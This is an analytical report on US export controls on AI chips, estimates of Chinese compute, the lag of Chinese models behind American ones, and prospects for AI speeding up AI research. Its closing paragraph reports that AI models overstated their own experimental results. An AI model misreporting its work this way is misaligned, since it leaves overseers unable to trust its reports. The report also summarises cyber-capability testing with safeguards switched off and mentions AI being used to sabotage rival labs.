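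A customer might try to stay under the limit by renting a few hundred chips from each of ten companies. The rule counts linked data centres together, including those that share work over a network, so it should catch an attempt to train one model across all ten. It would be much less effective against a company that only wants to serve users, because the company could run a separate copy of its model at each site.

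The rule has other openings. BIS will consider licences case by case, so a friendlier administration could approve many of them. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks videos for a social media feed. These systems run on chips that can also train language models, so somebody has to check what the customer uses the chips for.

Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because BIS thinks chips sent there are unusually likely to end up elsewhere. American companies building data centres in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, which means much of the rule's effect is still to come.

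China's commerce ministry objected the day after BIS filed the rule, saying it disrupted normal trade and the global chip supply chain, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026).

### Why Huawei can't make enough chips

Huawei's chips were once as advanced as the best of its competitors'. In 2018 Huawei launched a phone chip made with TSMC's 7-nanometre process, weeks after Apple did, and in 2019 it released its first 7-nanometre AI chip, before Nvidia released one. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, gave this history at the same Senate hearing as Chhabra. In 2020 the US government cut Huawei off from TSMC. Huawei's best AI chip in 2026, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

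The company now depends on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Allen reports that SMIC ordered an EUV machine in 2018, but export controls blocked the sale. SMIC has to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light is too coarse to print the smallest features in one pass. Printing them in several passes takes longer and adds errors. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million.

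Huawei could make up for this with larger pieces of silicon, but a larger piece is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, only 12% of chips measuring 800 square millimetres made on the same production line would work.

The equipment controls also have a gap, because China can still buy older DUV machines as long as it doesn't use them for advanced chips. Chung cites industry experts who say the machines can produce Huawei's Ascend chips. Chung wants to ban such machines from the whole country, since it is much harder to enforce limits on how a factory uses a machine than on who can buy one.

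Memory is the tighter limit for now. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. But the best AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and China has only begun to make it in quantity. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the American controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production this year shows how much the company still depends on foreign memory:

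| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

These 1.5 million chips have about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips have the computing power of 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is just under 4% of Nvidia's. The figures are uncertain, and the true share could be as high as 6%. The comparison somewhat overstates Huawei's position, because its software is less mature than Nvidia's and gets less work out of each chip. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, failed even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

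Forecasters have underestimated how many chips Huawei can make. In December 2025, McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips that year, a deliberately aggressive figure that was twice the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make that many. But McGuire's conclusion that Huawei is far behind Nvidia still holds, because even under the aggressive assumption, Huawei's output would have been about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 4% in 2026.

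Epoch AI expects memory to account for less of Nvidia's lead over Huawei, and chip performance for more. Nvidia's usable memory would be 73 times what China makes for Huawei in 2026, but 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories make more HBM. Over the same period, Nvidia's chips would improve faster than Huawei's, increasing their advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory from about three times to nine. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output of computing power would stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In a very optimistic case for China's memory makers, Huawei's output in 2030 would reach 12 to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

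### Smuggling

Figures for smuggled chips are estimates, because nobody keeps records that outsiders can check. For 2024, ChinaTalk uses a think tank's median estimate of 140,000 chips, with a range from 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, it ran its own simulation, which drew a random value for each uncertain quantity many thousands of times. The median result was equivalent to 312,000 H100s, with a range from 176,000 to 565,000.

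One news story can change such an estimate greatly. ChinaTalk put the median for 2025 at 240,000 until it learned of an alleged plot by executives at Supermicro, an American server maker, to sell China $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

These figures allow a rough test of Amodei's claim that smugglers would struggle to hide ten billion dollars' worth of trade. If the chips smuggled in 2025 were mostly Nvidia's B200, which has about 2.5 times the power of an H100, there were around 125,000 of them. Allen puts the price of a leading AI chip at $25,000 to $60,000, so together they would cost $3 billion to $7.5 billion. Smuggling seems to have grown well beyond a billion dollars a year, though it may still be below ten billion.

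Smuggled chips are also worth less than legal ones because Nvidia won't repair them. This is a serious problem for a company that wants to run tens of thousands of them together, though less so for one with a few hundred.

The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. The New York Times reported that the Justice Department is running a criminal investigation into whether the company diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its own inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, and then put off blacklisting Megaspeed for months.

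On 23 November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed and six other firms in Southeast Asia to its Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. Anyone who wants to send them goods covered by American export rules now needs a licence, which BIS will presumably refuse. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not state in the rule that a diversion had occurred. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The same article reports that Nvidia's board had reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive hours before the listing.

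The government hasn't said how many chips were involved, so the case is better evidence of slow enforcement than of large-scale smuggling. A week later, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett was still saying that Washington would tighten its controls if it confirmed that the most advanced chips had reached China.

### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk added up every source it could find, counting each chip by its power relative to an H100:

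| Source | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Renting is the biggest item, at 36% of the total, and also the least certain. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026), reported a lower share of up to a quarter. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could add over 60% to China's compute. Adding 60% to what China owns would make renting about 38% of the new total, close to ChinaTalk's 36%.

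Chinese companies can probably use rented chips abroad for large training runs. According to press reports, Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips can be used this way, because sending data over long distances causes delays. But the chips that train a model exchange data mostly with each other, inside the data centre, and the engineers giving them instructions can be far away.

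A second ChinaTalk article worked backwards from the models that Chinese companies train and serve, and also arrived at 2.8 million. But the match depends on the article's assumption that these companies use only 20% of their chips' capacity at any time, which it applied to a calculated minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents. If they use 40%, the estimate falls to 1.4 million.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* provides a better check. It puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 15%, and that of countries other than America and China at 10%. That would leave America with 75%, five times China's share, which is close to Rhodium Group's figure of six times. The article also estimates that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies.

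The much larger ratios in this debate leave out the foreign chips China buys, rents or smuggles. Nvidia's output in 2026 is about 25 times Huawei's, according to Epoch AI's figures. The Institute for Progress calculated that America would gain 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China by any route. Rhodium Group's ratio includes those foreign chips, so it is more useful for judging what the two countries' laboratories can do.

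### What tighter or looser rules would do

Set side by side, Rhodium Group's scenarios show how far policy could change that ratio:

| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The deals would allow Chinese customers to rent computing power only from the big American cloud providers, while strict enforcement would include withdrawing the H200 licences. Both scenarios assume that Washington stops smuggling and unregulated renting, which it has never managed to do. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely result is an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

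Stopping chip smuggling and rentals matters most over the next year or two, while controls on chipmaking machines and memory matter more towards 2030, as China's own output grows. Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei suggests that fast growth would require nearly everything to go right for China's factories.

Congress could close some of the remaining gaps. The November rule applies to shipments of chips to foreign data centres, so it doesn't clearly stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would extend export-control law to cloud services. The AI OVERWATCH Act and the SCALE Act also deal with lawful Chinese access to American chips, while the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the STOP Shells Act are meant to stop the diversion of controlled technology.

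Bills that haven't passed by the start of January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them. Michael McCaul, a senior House Republican, expects legislation on chip controls to have support from both parties in the next Congress.

Tang and Tran warn that companies that can no longer rent chips may try harder to smuggle them. Blocking rentals would therefore probably reduce China's compute by less than the amount it now rents.

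### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Huang and others argue that controls have pushed China into building its own chip industry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says the rollout of Chinese chips seems to have sped up as American controls tightened. Huawei's production figures are consistent with this. The company reportedly made 200,000 AI chips in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, and should make 1.5 million in 2026.

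Controls have made China try harder to replace American technology. In April 2018 Washington cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American parts, and Allen says Chinese leaders treated this as a turning point. The next year the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers put more than 800 people to work full time on removing American technology from its production. No significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time, so the fear of future controls was enough to prompt this work.

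But trying harder doesn't guarantee success. Allen cites a 2024 review of the targets Beijing set in 2015, which found that China would probably beat its goals for designing and manufacturing chips but might miss those for chipmaking equipment and materials. Allen thinks China's progress in each part of the industry depends mostly on how difficult the technology is, and much less on whether America restricts it.

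Huawei's growth has also depended heavily on foreign suppliers. McGuire says TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls. Epoch AI says Huawei got them by buying wafers through another company, Sophgo. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. So part of the apparent acceleration came from leaks in the controls.

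Huang's argument is stronger against some controls than others. Bans on Nvidia's sales give Huawei customers who find the faults in its software, and Epoch AI thinks this could eventually make that software competitive. Controls on EUV machines and HBM instead hurt Huawei by limiting how many chips it can make for those customers. So even someone who fully accepts Huang's argument has good reason to keep ASML's best machines out of China.

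Huawei plans to work around its lack of EUV lithography by stacking layers of circuitry, which would let it fit more transistors into the same area. American controls don't cover much of the equipment for bonding the layers. But Huawei doesn't expect to use the method in an AI chip until 2030, and Nvidia plans to stack more advanced circuitry in 2028.

For now, the shortage of chips seems to hurt China more than the extra effort helps it. Xiang Ligang, who opposes American controls, told Global Times in November that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time", and named the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck. Huawei matched its rivals in 2019 but has since fallen about four years behind them, which is hard to explain if the controls helped it on balance.

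Better data could settle much of this. Cloud companies know which customers rent their chips, but when ChinaTalk asked the four biggest American providers how much of their compute serves Chinese firms, none answered. A rule requiring them to report that share to the government would replace the least certain figure in every estimate. For Huawei, it would help to know how many working chips SMIC produces from each wafer and how much usable HBM Chinese factories make.

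Huawei's output after the foreign stockpile runs out will also help test how strong China's own chip industry is. If output keeps growing quickly in 2027 on Chinese dies and Chinese HBM, the industry that export controls helped to spur is stronger than Epoch AI believes. If output falls, much of the recent growth came from foreign parts. Neither result would show exactly what China would have built without controls, but Beijing's 2015 targets offer a rough baseline, because it set them three years before the ZTE ban.

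## How far do Chinese models trail American ones?

American firms have about six times as much compute as Chinese firms, but on the broadest tests in 2026, the best Chinese models were only roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones. The gap is smaller in everyday coding and web design, and larger in hacking and very hard mathematics.

### Counting the gap in months

Evaluators measure the gap by taking a Chinese model's score on some scale and counting how many months earlier an American model first reached that score.

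Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) used early test results to estimate its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at 155.5, on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, scores slightly lower than Kimi K3, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, scores higher. American developers therefore passed Kimi K3's level between those dates, 4.4 to 5.3 months before Moonshot announced it.

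The score is uncertain, with a 90% range from 153.9 to 158.2. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the width of that range equals nearly four months of progress.

Another measure of the gap is how long China will need to match today's best American model. scaling01 calculated that, if past trends continued, a Chinese model would reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced it. That is more than twice Kimi K3's lag, because American models have been improving faster on this index than Chinese ones. Most published estimates cover only how long Chinese models took to match earlier American ones, because estimating future lags requires a forecast.

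### What the broad tests find

The ECI borrows a method from exam marking called item response theory, which estimates the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question together. This makes it possible to compare students who sat different papers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, uses a simple version:

probability of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

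A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and the chance rises as ability pulls ahead.

In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had examined. The model scored 800 on CAISI's scale, against 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, so CAISI put the gap at about eight months.

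CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to lead. But it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one of them to check that it was running the model properly.

Other estimates are similar or somewhat lower. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open-weight models with closed ones, which is nearly the same comparison because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. It found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three in an October 2025 study. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder.

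In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz guessed that the model trailed by six months, and by at least four. He added that "the months are denser now", and Edwards and Emberson's figures support him. Their four-month lag corresponds to a gap of eight ECI points, which would have taken about seven months to build up at the older pace of 14 points a year. The same lag now means a bigger difference in ability than it did two years ago.

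### Why other estimates are smaller

Many people think China is closer than this. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had "reset the AI race overnight". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the model had overturned the conventional view that the gap was six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University estimated the gap at two to three months.

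Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind, on benchmarks that DeepSeek selected. CAISI added tests that DeepSeek had not reported:

| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Expert-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 81% | 74% |
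| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |

A developer can train a model for a public test, either deliberately or because the questions leaked into the training data, but can't easily do this for a private one. Privacy is at most part of the explanation, because CAISI drew its hacking challenges from a public platform. The first two tests are also too easy to separate good models from very good ones.

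Percentage gaps between American and Chinese models can be misleading. Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the performance gap shrank from 15% early in 2026 to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in the spring, according to Caixin Global (2026). Only three points separated GPT-5.5 from DeepSeek V4 Pro on competition mathematics, yet CAISI found DeepSeek eight months behind overall.

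The measured gap also depends on how much weight an index gives each test. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, less than a third of its lag on the ECI. Agent tasks and short coding problems, which Chinese laboratories are particularly good at, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. scaling01 regards this index as a measure of everyday usefulness, which seems right, and a business choosing a model may well care more about that than about general ability.

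The index also changes, so the July and October scores aren't comparable. Kimi K3 scored 57 in July, and its successor, K3.1 Pro, scored 55 in October. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) nevertheless reported a gain of 11 points, evidently because Artificial Analysis had made its index harder in the meantime. K3.1 Pro came fourth on the new version. In Moonshot's own tests of coding agents, it finished within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

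Kimi K3's performance was very uneven. It ranked first for building web pages, with 1,679 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. If those points work like chess ratings, people would prefer Kimi's page in about 57 of every 100 comparisons. But it solved only about 39% of the problems on the hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath test, and it did worse on FrontierMath than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

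Kimi K3's weakness at hacking is even clearer. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The best American models ran code of their choosing on the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while two American models did so six and seven times. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what the models can do, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the testers did.

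The gap narrows again when models are compared on price. On five of seven tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less per solved task than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model CAISI thought most comparable. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Kimi K3 cost $2.03 a task on a test of web research, half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Mowshowitz notes that Moonshot ran Kimi K3 at maximum effort in its benchmarks, usually with far more tokens than Fable or Sol use in similar tests. A company with a fixed budget might reasonably see no gap, but a general worried about cyberattacks will care about the most capable model at any price.

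These comparisons use release dates, but American laboratories often have stronger models that they haven't released. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. Chinese laboratories hold models back too, but scaling01 thinks American companies test theirs more thoroughly for safety, which could add another month to the real gap.

### Distillation

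Chinese models may be so close partly because their developers learn from American ones. To distill a rival's model, a developer sends it many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to answer similarly. It can also have the rival's model grade its own model's attempts, then reinforce the best ones. In the strict technical sense, distillation requires direct access to the stronger model, which a paying customer doesn't have. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission, since the technique itself is ordinary, and scaling01 suspects that Anthropic made Fable 5 by distilling its own larger model, Mythos.

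The White House accused Chinese companies of this in April 2026, and China denied it. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, has also accused Moonshot by name of distilling Anthropic's models. In September Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, and OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). OpenAI hides most of this reasoning, which is the working a model writes out before it answers. It is especially useful for training because it contains the steps as well as the result.

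Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Moonshot, and outsiders can't inspect the two American companies' logs. Even if the logs are accurate, they can't show how much the copied answers improved Moonshot's model, Kimi.

If each exchange averaged 3,500 tokens, as a person's request on OpenRouter does, 23 million exchanges would provide about 80 billion tokens for distillation. That is far too little to replace pre-training, which takes many trillions of tokens for a large model, but it is a lot for post-training. Mowshowitz calls Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled" and judges its post-training to be closer to the American frontier than its pre-training, as one would expect if distillation mainly helped post-training.

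The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's poor hacking results support the accusations of copying. This makes sense, because the safeguards on public American models block many requests for working attacks, which leaves few such answers to copy. But Kimi K3 is also weak at hard mathematics, and nobody blocks questions about that, so missing answers can't explain both weaknesses. Copying solutions may teach a model much less about problems that require a long search for the right idea.

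The delays reported after OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy are better evidence. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because of these safeguards (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Another source said that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. Washington's limits on renting chips abroad took effect only on 19 November, probably too late to be the main cause of Z.ai's delay. If the sources are right, distillation mattered enough to these companies that losing some of it disrupted their schedules.

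Distillation doesn't account for all of China's progress. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025. Distillation is one of several possible reasons that scaling01 lists. Followers can also see which methods have worked for the leaders, and laboratories may be training specifically for the skills that the index rewards. Because scaling01 studied only the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, its comparison also tends to make Chinese progress look faster.

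### Forecasts for 2027

According to the same Reuters report, Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Kimi K4 would then arrive around mid-2027. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 could slip to the first quarter or later. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a gap of up to nine months.

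Longer intervals between releases would increase Moonshot's average lag even if each new model were as close to American models at release as the last. If every Kimi model were five months behind at release and a new one came out every six months, Moonshot's lag would grow to 11 months just before each release and average eight. With a release every twelve months, it would grow to 17 months and average 11. The national gap would widen by less, because other Chinese laboratories publish models in between and Moonshot can improve an old base model, as it did with K3.1 Pro.

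Reuters's sources for this were anonymous, but they had little obvious reason to exaggerate, since Moonshot hopes to sell shares in Hong Kong in early 2027 and news of delays could hurt the sale. The forecast also depends on a complete loss of overseas compute, which Moonshot is trying to avoid by renting more in Europe and approaching Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai has released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says matches models three or four times its size.

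Forecasts that extrapolate from past trends depend heavily on the choice of index. In July scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but would never catch up on the ECI. Both projections came before the tighter limits on remote access and the latest safeguards slowed Z.ai and Moonshot, so both are probably somewhat too favorable to China.

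### What the gap can show about export controls

The size of the gap is weak evidence for or against export controls, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without the controls. Opponents can point out that China is only months behind, and supporters can reply that it is still behind.

If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, a country with a sixth of the leader's compute would need about 15 months to match what the leader can build today. The measured gap is at most half that. Distillation may explain some of the difference, and so may the relative ease of repeating what others have already done. American companies also use much of their compute to serve customers, so their advantage in training new models may be smaller than six to one.

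Moonshot built Kimi K3 using compute that the export controls were meant to deny it. Nvidia chips in other countries were decisive for the model's development, according to a report in The Information cited by KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). Kimi K3 is therefore good evidence that leaky controls didn't keep China far behind, but weak evidence about what strict ones would do.

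Talent and money also affect the gap. China's engineers would keep its models competitive under almost any policy, but its laboratories have smaller budgets, which would hold them back even if they could buy all the chips they wanted. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, says that China also needs to catch up in fundamental AI architecture and produce more original breakthroughs, which no change in American export rules would provide.

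Washington restricted remote access to compute just as American companies were getting better at stopping distillation, so the effects of the two will be hard to separate over the next year. Comparing Moonshot with Z.ai could help. Both face the safeguards against distillation, but Moonshot trains its models on compute it rents abroad, whereas Z.ai has its own data centre, now partly running, that uses Chinese chips. If Moonshot falls behind much faster than Z.ai in 2027, the loss of compute is the likelier cause.

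## Would a lead in AI be decisive?

Some people think a six-month lead in AI could be worth far more than one in shipbuilding, where a rival can launch the same ship six months later and the leader gains little. They fear, or hope, that an AI lead could become decisive, meaning that rivals could neither catch up nor stop the leader from imposing its will. According to Rhodium Group, the fundamental question is whether full recursive self-improvement would give the leader such an advantage or have its effects gradually. Anthropic and many supporters of chip controls expect it to give the leader a decisive advantage. Jensen Huang treats self-improvement as a normal step in AI development.

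### How a lead of months could last

Suppose America is six months ahead. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has been rising by about 14 points a year, so the lead is seven points. American laboratories then automate their research and double their speed to 28 points a year. China needs six months to reach the level at which America automated, and by then America is 14 points ahead. If Chinese laboratories then automate and double their speed too, the gap stays at 14 points, which at the new speed is still only six months of progress.

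Faster progress therefore makes each month of lead worth more, but it doesn't make the lead longer. The lead lengthens only if something slows the follower down. The follower might have too few chips to repeat what the leader did, or the leader might use its better models to break into the follower's laboratories and sabotage their work.

A big enough speed-up in research could matter even if the lead stayed at six months. If research ran ten times as fast, six months would bring five years of progress at the old pace. Amodei's comparison of swordsmen with Marines assumed a lead of only three years. So the case for a decisive lead depends on how much AI can speed up research and whether better models quickly turn into power.

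### Power through adoption

Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a technology with many uses makes a country powerful when businesses throughout the economy adopt it, which depends more on a large supply of ordinary engineers than on inventing it first. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding says it didn't because the United States was better at putting computers to use across its whole economy.

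Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products, and from the still slower work of changing how organisations operate. A hospital that buys an accurate diagnostic model still has to test it, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. A better model doesn't speed up most of this work.

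This argument is convincing about economic growth but less so about hacking. A government could use a model like Mythos Preview with a few hundred specialists and a data centre, without any change in the rest of the economy. A lead of a few months is immediately valuable for espionage and for fixing one's own software before an enemy attacks it.

A decisive lead would require much more. China has nuclear weapons, so America could not safely dictate to it without finding and disabling nearly all of them. That would probably take new sensors and weapons, which factories have to build and soldiers have to learn to use. An AI that was years ahead might speed up that work too, but the work would still face the delays described by Ding and by Narayanan and Kapoor.

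### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks, until late October 2026. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

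In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this guess. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

A comment on the METR findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason, and AI agents were too weak then to have caused it. Anthropic's doubling in late 2025 looks much the same, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but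 thinks AI is the main reason that progress has stayed fast. Its evidence for that is redacted. METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and some researchers close to the subject had expected a much smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

OpenAI published more of its data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), its chief scientist released the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any post-training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms,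 as is usual, the probability that its models typically give to the correct next token was rising by 2% a year and is now rising by 17%.

This doesn't mean that models are getting better seven times as fast. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Most of the progress in those years came from post-training, which loss doesn't measure. Capability indices don't show the break in trend seen in OpenAI's loss, and METR has suggested this is because models differ in how well they use a longer answer, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

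AI may not have caused the break, either. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model it finished around March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, the fall in loss is largely a one-off and should slow in 2027.

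Google DeepMind has given mixed accounts of how much AI is speeding up its own development. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its progress, and said that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. In late November, just after the company had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains. He didn't claim that the process runs by itself, and said humans would keep overseeing it, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). AI companies have a financial reason to talk about self-improvement. Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, has called it a key part of the case for investing in AI, while admitting that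 today's revenue can't justify the spending, according to The Next Web.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI can do the inventive part of research. Models were asked to come up with a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments, the best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated the results.

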